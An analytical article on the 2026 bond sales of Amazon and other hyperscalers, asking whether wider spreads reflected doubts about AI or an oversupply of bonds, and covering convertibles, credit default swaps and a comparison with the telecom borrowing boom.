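By late July, most of the bonds that hyperscalers had sold in 2026 were worth less than their buyers had paid. Murugaboopathy reported, based on LSEG data, that 78 of 91 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle bonds with comparable prices had higher yields on 28 July than at issue. The median increase was about 22 basis points.

Murugaboopathy presented the count as a sign that hyperscaler bonds were performing worse. It does show that their owners had lost money, but it measures yields, which include the Treasury yield as well as the spread. The ten-year Treasury yielded 4.60% on 28 July, according to Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026) for that day. Amazon's two sales of ten-year dollar notes in 2026 show how much this matters:

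| Amazon's ten-year notes | Treasury benchmark at issue | Treasury yield on 28 July | Rise in Amazon's yield if its spread had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 4.15% | 4.60% | about 45 basis points |
| July 2026 | 4.541% | 4.60% | about 6 basis points |

Both would have counted among the 78 even if investors' view of Amazon had stayed the same. The March notes could have yielded more than at issue even if their spread had narrowed by 40 basis points. A median rise of 22 basis points is therefore compatible with wider spreads on some bonds and narrower spreads on many others.

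The spread on Amazon's 30-year notes from March, for example, was 105 basis points at issue, and Sage's figure implies that it widened to about 110 after the July sale. The 30-year Treasury yield rose by roughly 35 basis points between the March sale and 28 July. If the spread was still 110 on that date, the notes yielded about 40 basis points more than at issue, and the rise in Treasury yields accounted for about 35 of those points.

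## Did investors doubt AI, or were there too many bonds?

Fortune based its warning about the AI boom on three facts about the July sale: Amazon paid extra yield on its longest bonds, orders fell relative to the amount on sale, and spreads on other hyperscalers' bonds widened. Gerut concluded from these that companies might be building slightly faster than investors were willing to lend, and that slowing demand could be a warning sign for the whole boom.

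All three facts are correct, and orders fell by more than she reported. The facts support the conclusion about the pace of lending fairly directly, but they support the warning about the boom only if lenders had noticed a weakness in the AI business or if more expensive borrowing would make companies build less. Gerut's article offers little evidence for either. It also reports Bank of America's view that investors had expected most of the heavy spending and that their resistance was not yet significant.

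Lenders who ask for more yield may fear that AI spending will weaken the borrower, or they may trust the borrower but already own enough of its bonds. A slightly higher spread or a few months without new sales should bring back lenders who just own enough. Lenders who doubt the borrower are harder to win over, because paying them more interest weakens the borrower a little more.

### Why would investors turn down a safe borrower?

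Many funds limit how much they can lend to one company. Suppose a $1 billion fund can hold at most 2%, or $20 million, in Amazon's bonds. If it bought $15 million in March, it can buy only $5 million more in July, however wide the spread. As more funds reach their limits, the banks have to sell to the investors who are left, some of whom will want a higher yield. MUFG (2026) listed such limits among ten reasons why spreads on big technology companies' dollar bonds had widened by mid-July.

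These limits make sense even when default is unlikely. The hyperscalers all depend on demand for computing, so a fund that already owns Alphabet's and Meta's bonds would spread its risk better by buying a railway's bonds than by buying Amazon's.

Index funds supply some automatic demand for new bonds, because most bond indexes weight each company by the value of its outstanding bonds, so a company that borrows more gets a larger weight. *Après-moi, le déluge*, a commentary from the fund manager Janus Henderson (Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga, 2026), puts the value of the bonds in a widely used index of US corporate debt at $7.6 trillion at the end of June. Amazon's new fixed-rate notes would add about 0.3% to that, and a $10 billion fund that copies the index would have to buy roughly $32 million of them. But a fund with no new cash has to sell other bonds to pay for the notes, and managers who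 choose their own bonds can hold a smaller share of them than the index does.

Technology companies' weight in the index was growing quickly. They made up about 10% of it, or $767 billion, and their share would reach 18% if they added $250 billion of debt a year for three years and nothing else in the index grew. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) put the hyperscalers alone at around 4% of investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds with maturities of 30 years or more. The strain was therefore likely to appear first in long bonds, where Amazon paid its largest concession.

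Investors can also gain by waiting. Suppose a fund is considering Amazon's 30-year notes at a spread of 110 basis points. It thinks that another large sale may come within three months and widen spreads by 20 basis points, as the July sale did to one of Amazon's older bonds:

- If the fund buys now, it earns a quarter of 1.10%, or about 0.28%, more than Treasuries over the three months.
- If the new sale then happens, the notes lose about 2.8% of their value, roughly ten times as much.

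The fund does better to wait if it thinks the chance of such a sale is above about 10%, assuming spreads otherwise stay the same. BNY thought some of the widening in 2026 came from investors who wanted protection against this loss. One investor described the result to GlobalCapital, saying that the more bonds hyperscalers sell, the less urgency anyone feels about buying the next one. Amazon's reported plan to sell no more dollar bonds in 2026 could only partly reassure such investors, because the other hyperscalers had made no similar statement.

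### How many bonds were there?

Published totals for 2026 vary widely because they count different companies and different kinds of funding:

| Total | What it counts | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $194 billion | Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (Reuters) | to 7 July |
| $236 billion | AI-related debt worldwide (Morgan Stanley) | to 31 May |
| $270 billion | AI-related bonds (Bank of America) | to about 7 July |
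| $302 billion | Bonds and shares from five hyperscalers (S&P) | to 22 July |
| $335 billion | AI-linked debt worldwide (Bloomberg) | to 7 July |
| $489 billion | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | to late July |

Bank of America also counted $194 billion for the hyperscalers. Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, which would bring the total to $244 billion. Other AI-related borrowers probably account for the remaining $26 billion of the bank's $270 billion total. Bloomberg's total, which TTNews carried, is higher and probably covers more borrowers and more types of debt.

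The $302 billion total in Axios includes money that companies raised by selling shares as well as bonds. Alphabet's share sale alone brought in $85 billion. Without it, the total would be about $217 billion, much closer to the other counts.

All these totals show rapid growth. In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, an article for J.P. Morgan Asset Management, Jackson and Liu (2026) put hyperscalers' bond sales at $17 billion in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first six months of 2026. Reuters gives the same $194 billion but includes Amazon's July sale, so one of the two periods is probably imprecise.

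Investors also had to guess how many bonds were still to come. Three forecasts cover the same five hyperscalers:

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | about $240 billion | not given |
| Goldman Sachs | about $250 billion | $400 billion |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | $279 billion | $220 billion to $300 billion |

Goldman's forecast, which Murugaboopathy reported, implies 60% more bonds in 2027 than in 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's range is from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 8%. Goldman expected debt to equal around 35% of hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027, which implies spending of over $1.1 trillion. Morgan Stanley also expected hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion that year, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

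Overall demand for corporate bonds was strong. BNY reported that American investment-grade bond sales had passed a record $1.5 trillion by August, while average spreads stayed near their narrowest since the COVID-19 pandemic. It attributed the demand to high Treasury yields, which raised the total return on corporate bonds even though spreads were small. If there were too many bonds, it was therefore because a handful of similar companies had sold too many.

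### Who blamed supply, and who doubted AI?

Banks mostly blamed supply. JPMorgan's strategists thought investors were adjusting to a faster pace of borrowing, and Goldman Sachs expected market saturation and the small number of issuers to become tighter constraints. But both banks had helped run Amazon's sale, and banks that earn fees from hyperscalers have a reason to prefer this explanation to one that questions their clients' finances.

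Donahue and colleagues had no such role in the sale, and they too stressed the supply of bonds. They thought worries about whether AI would pay off might start to fade, citing rapid revenue growth at Anthropic and a shortage of computing power, but they were still cautious about technology companies' bonds. Their position shows that an investor can avoid hyperscalers' bonds without doubting AI.

They also compared technology and industrial companies rated in the BBB tier. Both groups' spreads averaged around 100 basis points in November 2025. By the end of June 2026, technology spreads had widened by about 10 basis points and industrial spreads had narrowed by about the same amount. The comparison removes most differences in credit rating, but it can't separate supply from doubts about AI, because both mainly affect technology companies. MUFG also mentions that investors feared AI agents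 would take business from traditional software companies, so part of the rise in technology spreads may reflect a belief that AI works well.

Other investors were less sure that the spending would pay off. Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory told Reuters that companies were investing very large sums on a bet that returns would come later. He also saw no end to the supply of bonds, which he said put pressure on spreads. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) said the central question was whether demand for AI infrastructure would be large enough, and come soon enough, to justify the investment. Manish Kabra of the French bank Société Générale pointed to the fall in hyperscalers' free cash flow as AI spending outpaced the cash coming in, according to Financial News' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026).

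Moody's analysts took a position between these views. They wrote in July that most of the companies' credit measures were "still very strong", but that the structure of their balance sheets was changing as they borrowed more.

Some of the clearest signs of doubt came too late to affect orders for Amazon's bonds on 7 July. S&P unexpectedly cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, just above junk, on 9 July. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an AI model much cheaper than the leading American ones. Ma reported that its release had set off a further fall in AI-related shares, because cheap models might leave American AI companies with less revenue to spend on data centers. These events may have affected investors' views of hyperscalers later in July.

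### How much of the spread could pay for default?

Suppose that Amazon's 80-basis-point spread on its ten-year notes did nothing except cover expected losses from default. If lenders recovered 40% of their money in a default, they would lose 60%. The yearly chance of default would then be:

0.80% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.33%

Amazon's chance of surviving five years would be (1 − 0.0133)⁵, or about 93.5%, which leaves a 6.5% chance of default. The same calculation for the five-year notes, at a spread of 55 basis points, gives a 4.5% chance of default. S&P's records of past defaults give much lower figures. The rates for A− and BBB− companies come from Sheridan (2026), writing for the Australian bond dealer FIIG, and the AAA rate comes from S&P Global's *Ratings*.

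| | Chance of default within five years |
|---|---|
| Implied by Amazon's ten-year spread | 6.5% |
| Implied by Amazon's five-year spread | 4.5% |
| Companies rated BBB−, historical average | 2.31% |
| Companies rated A−, historical average | 0.41% |
| Companies rated AAA, historical average | 0.34% |

S&P rates Amazon AA, which is above A−, yet the five-year spread implies a chance of default 11 times the A− average and about twice the average for BBB−, Oracle's new rating. Almost nobody believed Amazon was that likely to default, so most of its spread, like that of other corporate bonds, must compensate investors for something else. At the historical A− default rate, expected losses would justify only about 5 of the spread's 80 basis points.

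This calculation is much less informative about why the spread changed. Amazon's ten-year spread widened by 5 basis points between March and July. If that increase were entirely compensation for default risk, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to the five-year chance of default, roughly doubling the A− average. An investor could reasonably have raised an estimate by that much after seeing Amazon's spending plans. The 25-point increase since November is harder to explain this way because it would add about 2 percentage points, five times the A− average.

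Large companies also rarely go straight from a high rating to default. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year, 97 were already in the lowest tier, CCC and below, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). The more realistic danger for Amazon's lenders is that its credit quality slowly declines and its bonds lose value.

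### What happened when telecom companies flooded the market?

Between October 1999 and July 2001, European telecom companies borrowed on a similar scale, relative to their market, to bid for mobile-phone licenses. They accounted for 46% of the debt that non-financial companies sold in Europe in that period. In *Illiquidity Spillovers*, Newman and Rierson (2004) studied how each new sale affected telecom bonds already trading.

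They related weekly changes in the spreads on existing bonds to the size and duration of new issues. To separate the effect of supply from that of bad news, they adjusted for changes in share prices, interest rates and each company's apparent closeness to default. The largest sale in their data was Deutsche Telekom's €15.5 billion issue in June 2000. They estimated that it widened spreads on other telecom bonds by about 10 basis points in the week of the sale, and that half of this effect disappeared within about 15 trading days.

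Their explanation centers on dealers and other middlemen, who initially buy more of a new issue than they want to keep. Until they find long-term owners, they already carry a lot of telecom risk and will pay less for any telecom bond. In the model, the excess left after *t* days is:

excess = S × e^(−λt)

Here S is the excess on the day of the sale and λ measures how quickly the middlemen find buyers. If the effect on spreads shrinks at the same rate as the excess, a half-life of 15 days means λ is about 0.046, so around 4.5% of the remaining effect disappears each day.

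Other traders could end the effect sooner by buying the cheap bonds and waiting for their prices to recover. But Newman and Rierson calculated that the expected profit was small for the risk, even before trading costs.

A temporary effect can last if sales come often enough. Suppose each sale widens spreads by 10 basis points and another follows every 21 trading days, about once a month. Only 62% of the effect fades before the next sale, so the remainder builds up. After several sales, spreads would move between about 6 and 16 basis points above their normal level. Very large AI-related bond sales came almost this often in 2026, so wider spreads could have persisted even if nobody's opinion of the borrowers had changed.

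Newman and Rierson did not think the telecom sales had widened spreads by revealing bad news about the borrowers, because the effect remained after they adjusted for share prices and later faded. It also peaked when companies sold the bonds, not when they announced their plans. Newspapers had first reported Deutsche Telekom's intentions almost two months before its sale, so investors learned little from the sale itself.

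Amazon's July sale doesn't allow the same comparison of dates, because the company announced and sold the notes on one day. Investors had to absorb $25 billion of bonds just as they learned that Amazon wanted to borrow more than they had expected. The surprise may have increased the effect on spreads. Deutsche Telekom's sale equaled about 15% of the telecom bonds then outstanding, while Amazon's equaled about 7% of hyperscalers' dollar debt. Yet hyperscalers' spreads widened by 6 to 15 basis points in one day, about as much as telecom spreads had widened in a week.

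### What did default insurance show?

A credit default swap, or CDS, insures a lender against default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. A premium of 57 basis points means insuring $10 million of debt costs $57,000 a year. Traders can create new swaps on demand, so a large bond sale doesn't directly add to the supply of swaps. If investors worried only about the number of bonds, bond spreads should rise by more than swap premiums. Newman and Rierson wanted to use swaps to check their results, but too few swap prices existed at the time.

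When lenders worry about the borrower itself, the price of insuring its debt against default can rise faster than the spread on its bonds, as it did for SpaceX. Between late June and 17 July, the spread on SpaceX's five-year bonds rose from 110 to 142 basis points, according to MUFG, while the premium on its five-year credit default swaps rose from 110 to 158.

The evidence for Amazon is less clear. MUFG identifies hyperscalers by their S&P ratings, and Amazon is the only one rated AA. MUFG put the five-year swap premium for the AA company at 57 basis points on 17 July, ten days after Amazon sold its five-year notes at a spread of 55. Swap premiums and bond spreads use different base rates, so they are only roughly comparable, but the small gap gives no sign of a large supply effect on five-year debt. Swaps are less useful for testing the 30- and 40-year notes, because most swap trading is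 in five-year contracts.

Insuring Amazon's debt also cost more than the 51 basis points for an index of investment-grade companies, even though their average rating, about A−, was well below Amazon's. Fear of default could explain the difference, but so could demand for hedges. MUFG reported that banks and other institutions were increasingly using swaps to offset their exposure to hyperscalers. A bank near its limit on lending to the industry may buy insurance on Amazon to reduce that exposure, even if it doesn't expect a default. Heavy borrowing can therefore raise swap premiums as well as bond spreads.

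Premiums for Amazon and several other AI companies reached record highs in late July, according to Financial News's summary of a Financial Times report. Oracle, however, caused much of the alarm. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026) examined a widely shared chart in which a basket of swaps on five hyperscalers rose from 115 to 162 basis points. Oracle's premium had risen from less than 50 in mid-2025 to about 200, while the other four had risen much less. The five premiums in MUFG's data average only about 85, so the basket must have given Oracle a very large weight or measured something else.

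MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) found a different sign of concern. After 21 July, spreads on the bonds of every hyperscaler it covered except Apple tended to widen when the company's shares fell. This pattern is normal for junk bonds, because a fall in the share price can mean lenders have less protection, but it is unusual for highly rated companies. MSCI still considered the risk of default extremely remote, and thought investors might simply be paying closer attention to AI in every market at once.

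### What did ratings and maturities show?

Fitch gave Amazon's July notes a stable outlook, according to The DESK, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon. Amazon's debt was about half its shareholders' equity, compared with an average of about 80% for S&P 500 companies, according to figures cited by Advisor Perspectives. These are signs of a strong borrower, but rating agencies often act after investors have changed their minds. S&P, for example, downgraded Oracle months after Oracle's swap premium had started to rise.

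Amazon's three- and five-year spreads did not widen between March and July, which suggests that lenders were not worried about the company running into trouble within a few years. Only the ten-year and longer spreads widened. That fits doubts about AI's distant future, but it also fits an excess of long bonds, because hyperscalers sold so many of them. Jackson and Liu add that American investors have less appetite for long corporate bonds than Europeans, whose pension funds need them to match payments due decades from now.

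Nvidia's sale on 15 June is a better test of these explanations. Nvidia sells the chips that fill AI data centers, so its revenue would fall sharply if the boom ended. Yet it paid a concession of only 5 basis points on its long bonds, according to BNY. Three weeks later, Amazon paid more than 20. Doubts about AI should have raised the cost for both. But Nvidia hadn't sold bonds for five years, so few funds would have been close to their limits, whereas Amazon had sold $67 billion in four currencies since March. The heavy losses on SpaceX's bonds between the two sales may explain part of the difference, but the contrast still suggests that supply was the main reason for Amazon's concession.

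### How can too many bonds become a credit problem?

Heavy spending on data centers can both weaken a hyperscaler's credit and lead it to sell more bonds, because it reduces free cash flow. Jackson and Liu found that hyperscalers' spreads had closely followed their free cash flow. Goldman Sachs expected the group to spend about $750 billion in 2026 and to bring in roughly $778 billion from operations. That would leave only $28 billion for dividends, share purchases and investments in companies such as OpenAI.

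Servers bought with borrowed money are a greater danger to Amazon for the value they lose than for the interest on the debt. Suppose Amazon borrowed another $100 billion at July's average rate of 5.39% and spent it on servers that last six years. Interest would cost about $5.4 billion a year, and the servers would lose about $17 billion of value a year, which Amazon would have to deduct from its profits. If the servers earned nothing, the combined cost would equal nearly a quarter of Amazon's annualized first-quarter operating income. Amazon could still pay its lenders, but they would have much less protection against further losses.

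Bond totals also leave out some of what the companies owe. Axios cited an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the largest hyperscalers may have about $1.65 trillion of obligations outside their balance sheets, many of them commitments to lease buildings or equipment. A company has to make its lease payments even if its customers use less computing than it expected.

Oracle already relied more heavily on borrowing. It spent $55.7 billion on capital expenditure in its 2026 financial year and had negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion. Its debt had reached nearly $130 billion, about four times its equity. One more downgrade would make its bonds junk, and many funds that may hold only investment-grade debt would then have to sell them.

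Losses on existing bonds can reduce demand further, and BNY doubted that the Federal Reserve would support prices as it did in 2020. BNY saw no immediate cause for alarm. But if buyers withdraw, a company that relies on regular bond sales may have to pay a much higher yield or cut its spending.

The telecom companies' credit did weaken as they borrowed. The median rating of the bonds in Newman and Rierson's study fell two steps, from Aa3 to A2, between the first and second halves of a period of less than two years. A sale the size of Deutsche Telekom's also widened other companies' spreads more, by an estimated 12.9 basis points in the second half compared with 8.8 in the first. Newman and Rierson attributed the increase to the lower credit quality.

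## Did borrowing get harder for Amazon after July, and did its spending slow?

Amazon raised at least another $19 billion of debt between August and early December 2026, and its spending on data centers sped up. AI companies as a group had to offer wider spreads than in the first half of the year, and some of the weaker ones put off selling bonds.

The DESK's article on Amazon's "bumper debt offering" describes the July sale. Because it also discusses the earnings call of 30 July, it could suggest that Amazon sold more bonds in early August, which didn't happen. The article dates the $25 billion to July, and the maturities and interest rates it gives match those of the notes Amazon sold on 7 July. When analysts asked on the call how Amazon would pay for its spending, chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky said the company had "a lot of options".

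### The sterling bonds

Amazon sold its first sterling bonds on 9 September, raising £4.25 billion, or about $5.8 billion. It had planned to sell £1 billion at each of four maturities (three, six, 12 and 19 years), according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling bond sale* (2026). The extra £250 million went into the three-year bonds.

Sunil (2026), in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*, gives orders of about £12 billion before the banks cut the yield and £10.65 billion afterwards. Relative to the amount sold, that was better than in July:

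| | July, dollars | September, sterling |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cover ratio | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Final cover ratio | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Orders lost | 34% | 11% |

The sterling sale was less than a quarter the size of July's, though, and British investors had few bonds available from large technology companies. Alphabet's sterling sale in February is a closer comparison. It raised £5.5 billion, partly through a rare 100-year bond, and drew much stronger demand than Amazon's. Gordon Shannon of TwentyFour Asset Management said the difference showed that "demand is not unlimited", and attributed it to concern about constant borrowing by hyperscalers.

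The bonds yielded between about 5.2% and 6.7%, according to Business Quarter's *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut* (2026). Yields alone don't show whether investors wanted a wider spread from Amazon than in July.

### What happened to spreads in the autumn?

By September, investors were treating AI companies differently from other borrowers. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that other companies' spreads were close to their narrowest on record and that orders for their new bonds often far exceeded the amount on sale. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said recent bonds to finance pharmaceutical and insurance takeovers had needed little or no concession. But Alphabet had to offer a large one in August, even though its orders peaked at 4.6 times the amount on sale.

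The fund managers Reuters interviewed objected to how much hyperscalers were borrowing and how hard the borrowing was to predict, and some were reconsidering how much of the debt they would hold. They were not worried about default. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory also mentioned the "lack of visibility" into what the investments would earn, so doubts about AI remained.

Borrowing by the five hyperscalers then accelerated. They sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week from 29 October, which took their total for the year to $296 billion, according to Goldman Sachs research reported by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Goldman had forecast about $250 billion for the whole year. Microsoft alone raised more than $25 billion in its first dollar bond sale since 2017, less than a day after Goldman had predicted that it wouldn't need to borrow that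 quarter. Amazon is one of the five, but these figures don't show whether it sold any of the $67 billion.

Goldman's strategists also compared concessions. Set beside the estimate for Amazon's July sale by the research firm Informa, their figures suggest that July's terms had become normal for AI companies:

| New bonds | New-issue concession (basis points) |
|---|---|
| AI-related, average since the start of 2025 | about 8 |
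| Amazon, July 2026 | 13 to 19 |
| AI-related, early November 2026 | about 18 |
| Other companies, early November 2026 | less than 7 |

The November averages cover only a few days, and a handful of very large deals could have raised the AI figure. But that figure is more than twice the concession other companies paid in the same days, so general market conditions can't explain most of it.

Spreads across the whole market had widened too. The bond manager IR+M put the average spread on investment-grade dollar bonds at 74 basis points in early July. Goldman put it at about 89 on 4 November, 4 basis points below its March high, although the two may have used different indexes. Investors had also earned almost nothing for taking credit risk, as investment-grade bonds returned 0.1% more than Treasuries in the first ten months of the year.

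Shares in AI companies were falling by then. Alphabet's shares dropped sharply on 29 October after it reported slower growth and heavier spending than investors had hoped. Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading that day (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 6.4%.

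The fall on 5 November is a poor test of Fortune's warning because it also had a political cause. Democrats had just won control of Congress and several state governorships, and many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data centers. Goldman's economists doubted federal rules would change much, but thought local bans could affect about 45% of the data-center capacity planned in the United States. Such bans would slow construction even if lenders were willing to finance it.

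Goldman expected the average investment-grade spread to rise slightly above its March high of 93 basis points by early December. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters. The warning was about the system as a whole, not Amazon's ability to keep borrowing.

Press reports on Amazon's December debt sale mention no downgrade of its credit ratings. However, the company's long-term debt nearly doubled in the six months to the end of June, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). The July, September and December sales would bring that to about $173 billion if Amazon repaid nothing and borrowed nothing else. Operating income was about 21 times interest expense in the second quarter, down from 30 times in the first.

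### Did Amazon spend less?

In October Amazon kept to the $220 billion of capital expenditure it had planned for 2026 since late July. The $20 billion increase on its earlier plan was four-fifths as large as the July bond sale. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the latest twelve months:

| Twelve months to | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
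|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $148.5 billion | $161.4 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $147.3 billion | $169.0 billion | $210.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $1.2 billion | −$7.6 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| AWS revenue growth, latest quarter | 28% | 37% | 39% |

(Capital expenditure here is after subtracting proceeds from equipment sales and incentives.)

The twelve-month totals imply that Amazon spent between $73 billion and $78 billion in the third quarter, up from $53 billion in the second, assuming that its spending rose from each quarter of 2025 to the next. Some of the increase was probably payment for earlier work, because Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment had grown by $10.7 billion in the second quarter.

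By the same arithmetic, Amazon can keep to its $220 billion plan only if its payments fall to about $46 billion to $51 billion in the last three months of the year, a third or more below the third quarter. Such a fall would not show that lenders had forced Amazon to cut back, because Amazon set the annual figure in July and left it unchanged.

Amazon's other results supported the case for spending. AWS grew at its fastest rate in almost five years, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. Chief executive Andy Jassy forecast that AWS revenue would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and said customers were taking up new AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them. Lenders now had some evidence, lacking in July, that the new data centers were earning money, but Amazon also needed more outside funding than before.

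The other hyperscalers didn't slow down either. In July, Goldman expected the five to spend about $750 billion in 2026, slightly less than their operations would bring in. By November it calculated that their bond sales equaled 36% of the year's capital expenditure, which implies spending of about $820 billion. In the third quarter, the five together spent more cash than their operations brought in.

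### Why did Amazon's convertible notes pay only 0.75%?

On 1 December Amazon set the terms for $13 billion of convertible notes due on 15 January 2030. They pay 0.75% a year, compared with 4.6% on the three-year notes it sold in July. Buyers accepted the lower rate because convertible notes let them share in any large rise in Amazon's share price.

According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), each $1,000 note converts into the value of 2.9306 Amazon shares. Conversion therefore pays off only if the share price is above about $341.23 ($1,000 ÷ 2.9306), which was 30% above the closing price of $262.48 on 1 December. If the price never rises above $341.23, holders receive their $1,000 back.

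Amazon also agreed to spend about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, contracts with banks that pay Amazon when its share price is above $341.23. The payment stops growing once the price reaches $524.96, which is double the price on the day of the sale. Ignoring interest, each $1,000 note would work out like this at maturity:

| Amazon share price | Holder receives | Capped call pays Amazon | Amazon's net payment |
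|---|---|---|---|
| $262.48 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $400 | $1,172 | $172 | $1,000 |
| $524.96 | $1,538 | $538 | $1,000 |
| $600 | $1,758 | $538 | $1,220 |

The value of the conversion right can be estimated by asking what the notes would be worth without it. Suppose investors would want 4.6% a year on ordinary Amazon notes of this length, as they did in July. With interest compounded twice a year over about 6.23 half-years, the $1,000 repayment is worth:

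$1,000 ÷ (1.023)^6.23 ≈ $868

The small interest payments add about $21, bringing the total to $889. Investors paid $1,000, so they valued the conversion right at roughly $111 per note, or $1.4 billion across the whole sale. If Amazon's ordinary borrowing rate had risen to 5% by December, the right would have been worth about $121 per note.

The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of valuing options, gives a similar answer. It uses the share price, conversion price, time left, interest rate and expected share volatility. If Amazon's expected share volatility is 25% to 30% a year and the risk-free rate is about 4.2%, the conversion right is worth $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion.

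An investor who chose these notes over ordinary ones at 4.6% would give up about $120 of interest per note by January 2030. Amazon's shares would have to reach about $382, 46% above their price on the day of the sale, for conversion to make up for the lost interest.

Including the capped calls, the notes cost Amazon about 4.6% a year, almost exactly the rate on July's three-year notes. Amazon raised about $12.96 billion after the banks' discount, and paying for the capped calls leaves about $11.57 billion to spend. It must still repay $13 billion, plus 0.75% interest. The cost would be higher only if Amazon's shares more than doubled.

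Amazon therefore more likely sold the convertible notes to reach a different group of investors, including funds that specialize in them, than to borrow cheaply. Selling to those funds takes up less of the limited room that ordinary bond funds have for Amazon's debt. The notes also reduce Amazon's cash interest payments before 2030 to $97.5 million a year, compared with $598 million at July's three-year rate.

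The convertible sale closed on 4 December. Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*, calculated from Amazon's filing that the notes correspond to about 38.1 million shares. That is about 0.35% of the shares outstanding at the end of June. Amazon must repay the principal in cash, but can pay anything above it in cash or shares. As in July, Amazon said the money was for "general corporate purposes", and the filing does not tie it to any data center.

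### Did Amazon break its word on dollar borrowing?

The company sold the convertible notes in dollars in December, less than five months after Bloomberg's sources said the July deal met Amazon's dollar needs for 2026. But those sources had left room for "opportunistic" sales, so the December sale does not strictly contradict them.

Amazon had also added $20 billion to its spending plan since the July sale, and its free cash flow had fallen by almost $35 billion between the June and September reports. An investor who bought in July because Amazon seemed to have finished borrowing in dollars would have been disappointed. The convertible notes rank equally with the July notes, so in a bankruptcy holders of both would share the same assets.

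### Why would a limit matter more than a higher price?

An extra 20 basis points on $25 billion would cost Amazon $50 million a year. When it sold the notes, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and $50 million is 0.025% of that. At the later rate of $220 billion a year, Amazon spends $50 million in about two hours.

Amazon could afford even a much larger increase. If it borrowed the whole $42.4 billion that it was short in the year to September, and paid two percentage points more than before, the extra interest would be about $850 million a year, less than 1% of its annual operating income. If it borrowed that much every year at the same high spread, the extra interest would reach only about $4 billion a year after five years.

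If lenders would instead provide no more than $20 billion a year, whatever interest rate Amazon offered, Amazon would be $22.4 billion short, about 11% of its capital expenditure over those twelve months. It would have to use its savings, find money elsewhere or build less.

Lenders usually set such a limit gradually. As more funds reach their maximum holding of Amazon's bonds, the spread at first widens a little with each sale. If few buyers are left, even a much wider spread may raise little more money. The best reason to take July's concession seriously is that a concession can be an early sign of a limit even when its cost is trivial.

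In the Fortune article *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argued that credit may determine how fast the AI build-out goes. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit for the fund manager Invesco, so he is one of the people who would decide whether to keep buying the bonds.

In the autumn, investors bought $67 billion of hyperscaler bonds in about a week, and then $13 billion of Amazon's convertible notes after AI shares had fallen. This suggests that the strongest borrowers had not reached a limit. But Goldman thought the companies were raising money partly for 2027, because they knew they might not always be able to borrow. Its forecast for hyperscalers' bond sales in 2027 rose from $400 billion in July to $420 billion in September and $440 billion in November. The November forecast is about 50% more than they had sold in 2026 by early that month. Goldman also expected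 around $300 billion of debt for individual data-center projects, much of it competing for the same investors.

Amazon could have coped with a limit on borrowing for some time. It held $123.0 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, almost three times its cash shortfall for the year to September. But it could not count on having all of that for data centers, because it had spent nearly $40 billion in the first half of the year on acquisitions and stakes in other companies.

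### How else did companies raise money?

Companies that can't sell more bonds can sell shares instead. Eight companies, including Meta and Oracle, announced plans in 2026 to raise $486 billion through shares and related securities such as convertible notes, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮！亚马逊(AMZN.US)130亿美元可转债发行创纪录 科技巨头加速筹集资金* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's convertible sale. Some of the plans let a company sell new shares gradually at the market price, so it may raise less than it announced. The planned total is still much larger than the $296 billion of bonds that hyperscalers had sold by early November.

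Alphabet raised $85 billion earlier in the year by selling shares instead of borrowing. It never has to repay the money or pay interest on it, so the sale makes its existing bonds safer. But existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company afterwards. Selling shares is also least attractive after their price has fallen, as it had for many AI companies by November.

Technology companies can also borrow through special purpose vehicles, as Meta did in Texas. Typically, the vehicle borrows the money and owns the building, and the technology company pays rent that the vehicle uses to repay its lenders. This provides some extra funding, because investors who are near their limit on Meta's own bonds may be able to buy the vehicle's debt. A cautious investor would count both toward the same limit, because both depend on Meta's payments.

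Leasing chips can work the same way. SpaceX reported on 4 December that it had signed a lease under which another company may buy up to about $51.3 billion of computing equipment for SpaceX to use, according to Second Order by TKN. That is about twice what SpaceX raised in its June bond sale.

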